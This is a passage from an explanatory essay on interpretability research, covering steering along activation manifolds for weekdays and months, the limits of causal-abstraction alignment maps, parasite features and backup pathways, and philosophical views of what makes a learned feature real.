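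One of the clearest successes so far involves the days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. When the answer was Friday, the model gave most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so its output probabilities formed a circle too.

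They then compared distances in the two spaces, and did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Distances along the curve through the activations matched distances along the curve through the outputs much better than straight-line distances did:

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
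| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations don't show that the curve affects the output, so Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model from one day to another in 50 small steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Friday, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. When they steered in a straight line, as researchers usually do, probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from the interpretability company behind much of the work, adds that some likely outputs on the straight path weren't days.

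The researchers also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, without using the curve to guide the search. The resulting path bent in much the same way as the curve. This is far better evidence than showing that a vector has some effect, because the shape of the curve predicted a whole sequence of outputs.

However, they changed the activations at layer 28 of 32, where the model may already be preparing its answer. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) instead moved the activations around the weekday circle at layer 2. The model's later activations and outputs hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The weekdays looked more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than points on a continuous ring.

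If the ring were continuous, the points between Wednesday and Thursday should mean something, and earlier work had suggested they represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When they pushed the activation along the ring towards the next day, the model's guess of when a train would leave barely changed. An equal push in another direction, which they had found by comparing late times with early ones, shifted the guess by one to two hours. This is close to what Hacking had in mind, because they used a direction with a known effect to test something else.

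Steering along the curve still works better than steering in a straight line, so these results don't overturn the earlier finding. But researchers could steer the model smoothly through points that apparently don't represent anything, much as Bardeen and Brattain could inject positive charges that weren't particles.

### Matching an algorithm to a random network

To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers often use causal abstraction, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. This requires an *alignment map*, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables so that every swap of activations has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The map was simple for the small network above because particular neurons held $a$ and $b$. In a language model, a variable may be spread over thousands of numbers, so a method called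 *distributed alignment search* trains the map, adjusting it until the swaps have the same effects as in the algorithm.

This gives the map a chance to do the work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof makes four other assumptions:

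- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can be lined up with the algorithm's steps.

This result is possible because a flexible enough map can in effect carry out the algorithm itself, while the network only supplies a way to produce the output. If every input has its own activation, the activation contains all the information in the input. The map can compute the algorithm's answer from it, and then choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

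Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about names or giving and couldn't solve the task. The task was again to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and answers with the other name. With a flexible map, this algorithm predicted the result of every swap on examples that the researchers had not used to train the map.

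Restricting the map to linear functions removes much of the problem. A linear map can rotate the activations into a better set of directions, but it can't look up the right answer for each input. In the largest model (410 million parameters), linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. So the linear test could be used to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

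A map restricted to be linear will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. They also describe the map in their proof as "extreme overfitting", and it is not guaranteed to work on new inputs. Testing maps on very different inputs may therefore rule out some of the trivial matches, though the results from the random language models show that ordinary held-out examples are not always enough.

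### Changes that take the wrong route

An effect found with a linear map can also depend on a route the network does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is −1 for gloomy sentences and 1 for cheerful ones, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the output more cheerful if it were positive, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The network detects cheerful text somewhere else.

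Now swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The gloomy sentence has the activation (−1, 0) and the cheerful one (1, 0). Copying the diagonal part from the cheerful sentence into the gloomy one gives

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the output becomes more cheerful. The researchers have connected a number that the rest of the network doesn't use to one that otherwise never changes, but they could easily and mistakenly conclude that the diagonal direction represents sentiment in this network.

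*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who argued that an intervention isn't necessarily faulty just because it involves directions the network ignores. That seems right in general, since the difference between any two real activations usually includes some of these directions. But in the toy case the effect relies on a change that never happens in ordinary use, so it shows what the network could be made to do rather than how it normally recognises cheerful text.

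The 2026 paper shows that both halves of the false connection can be active in ordinary use. Its main example is a language model that matches its verbs to singular and plural subjects. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but feeds into nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. Swapping "man" for "woman" along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb can still change "is" to "are". This makes it look as if the model chooses verbs by gender, which it doesn't.

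This example is easy to detect because the model still writes "the woman is" without intervention. It would be harder to detect if the feature and the output normally occurred together. The researchers used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found such *parasite features* in real models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Researchers can check for these mistakes by separating the part of a direction that affects the output from the rest and seeing whether that part varies with the feature on ordinary inputs. That part is always 0 in the sentiment example, and in the grammar example it varies with the number of people, not their gender. A feature that passes this check at least has a normal route from the input to the output.

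Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because changing an important part of a network sometimes has no effect. The earlier toy network with two parts, A and B, answers 1 if either part is 1. If the input is 1 and researchers set A to 0, the answer stays the same because B is still 1, and they might wrongly conclude that A does nothing. In GPT-2, Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy the correct name into the answer, and other heads that did much of this copying when the researchers disabled the first set. Because of such *backup pathways*, an intervention that has no effect is weak evidence against a feature unless researchers have also disabled the likely substitutes.

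### What "real" could mean

Some disagreements about features would remain even if every intervention worked as intended, because people want different things from the word "real".

Realists think there is one correct account of what a network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen things that researchers have to posit and then discover. The best argument for this view is that trained networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. Something in their internal structure must make this possible, and an explanation that only reproduces the outputs could miss it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations at every layer. Realists hope for results like the one for networks that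 combine group elements, where researchers eventually found an account that explained two earlier ones and supported proofs of accuracy.

An example from Geiger and colleagues makes it harder to say what "one correct account" means. A second algorithm can also solve the task with two pairs of digits. It checks the first pair, works out the final answer directly from all four digits, and reports it. It has no separate variable for the result of the second check, but that result can be recovered from the first check and the final answer. The two algorithms therefore translate into each other exactly, including the effects of interventions, as long as the interventions are translated too. Changing one variable in the first algorithm may mean changing two in the second. A realist can reply that separate neurons hold the two checks in this network, which favours the first algorithm. That's a good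 reply for a small network whose neurons each represent one thing, but single neurons in language models usually don't, which is why researchers look for directions instead.

Pragmatists judge an account by what people can do with it. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention". They apply this to *feature splitting*, where a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Someone looking for the true list of features has to ask which size of SAE is right, while a pragmatist can use the broad feature to steer a conversation and the narrow ones to investigate a particular mistake. This position is attractive when several accounts work equally well. Its weakness is that an account also has to work in situations that haven't come up yet, and past usefulness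 may be a poor guide to those.

Structuralists care about relations more than individual features. The direction that represents Monday may depend on the random seed, but in several models Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, suggests that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge on the same ones. Structuralism also fits SAEs whose individual directions change between runs while the region they occupy stays the same.

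This structuralist view also faces Newman's objection to structural realism in physics, that relations with the right pattern are too easy to find. The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps comes close to demonstrating this. A structuralist needs to say which maps count, and why, before claiming that two networks share a structure. Even then, the shared structure might be mainly a property of the text. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from word counts, and even if the circle appears in every model, the models might not use it to answer questions about dates.

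### Experiments that could separate these views

Researchers can't use experiments to decide between two accounts that translate into each other perfectly. Otherwise, they could collect several accounts that pass the same tests, look for interventions where the accounts' predictions differ, and try those interventions on new kinds of input. Realists should expect one account to keep predicting best, including on interventions that nobody used to find it, while pragmatists should expect different accounts to do best at different jobs. If no account predicted much beyond the examples used to build it, realists would have little evidence for their view, and pragmatists would have fewer useful models than they had hoped.

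To test structuralism, researchers could train two networks with different designs on the same text and fit a linear map between their activations using eight of the twelve months. They could then use the map to carry steering directions for the other four months from one network into the other. If the carried directions worked, the relations between the months would be predicting effects in a network where nobody had looked for those directions. Researchers would have to fix the map before seeing the results because the same two systems can be aligned in more than one way, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. A randomly initialised network would show how much the map could achieve by itself. A third network, trained on text with the names of the months shuffled, would show whether the relations come from the text or from the way these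 networks are built.
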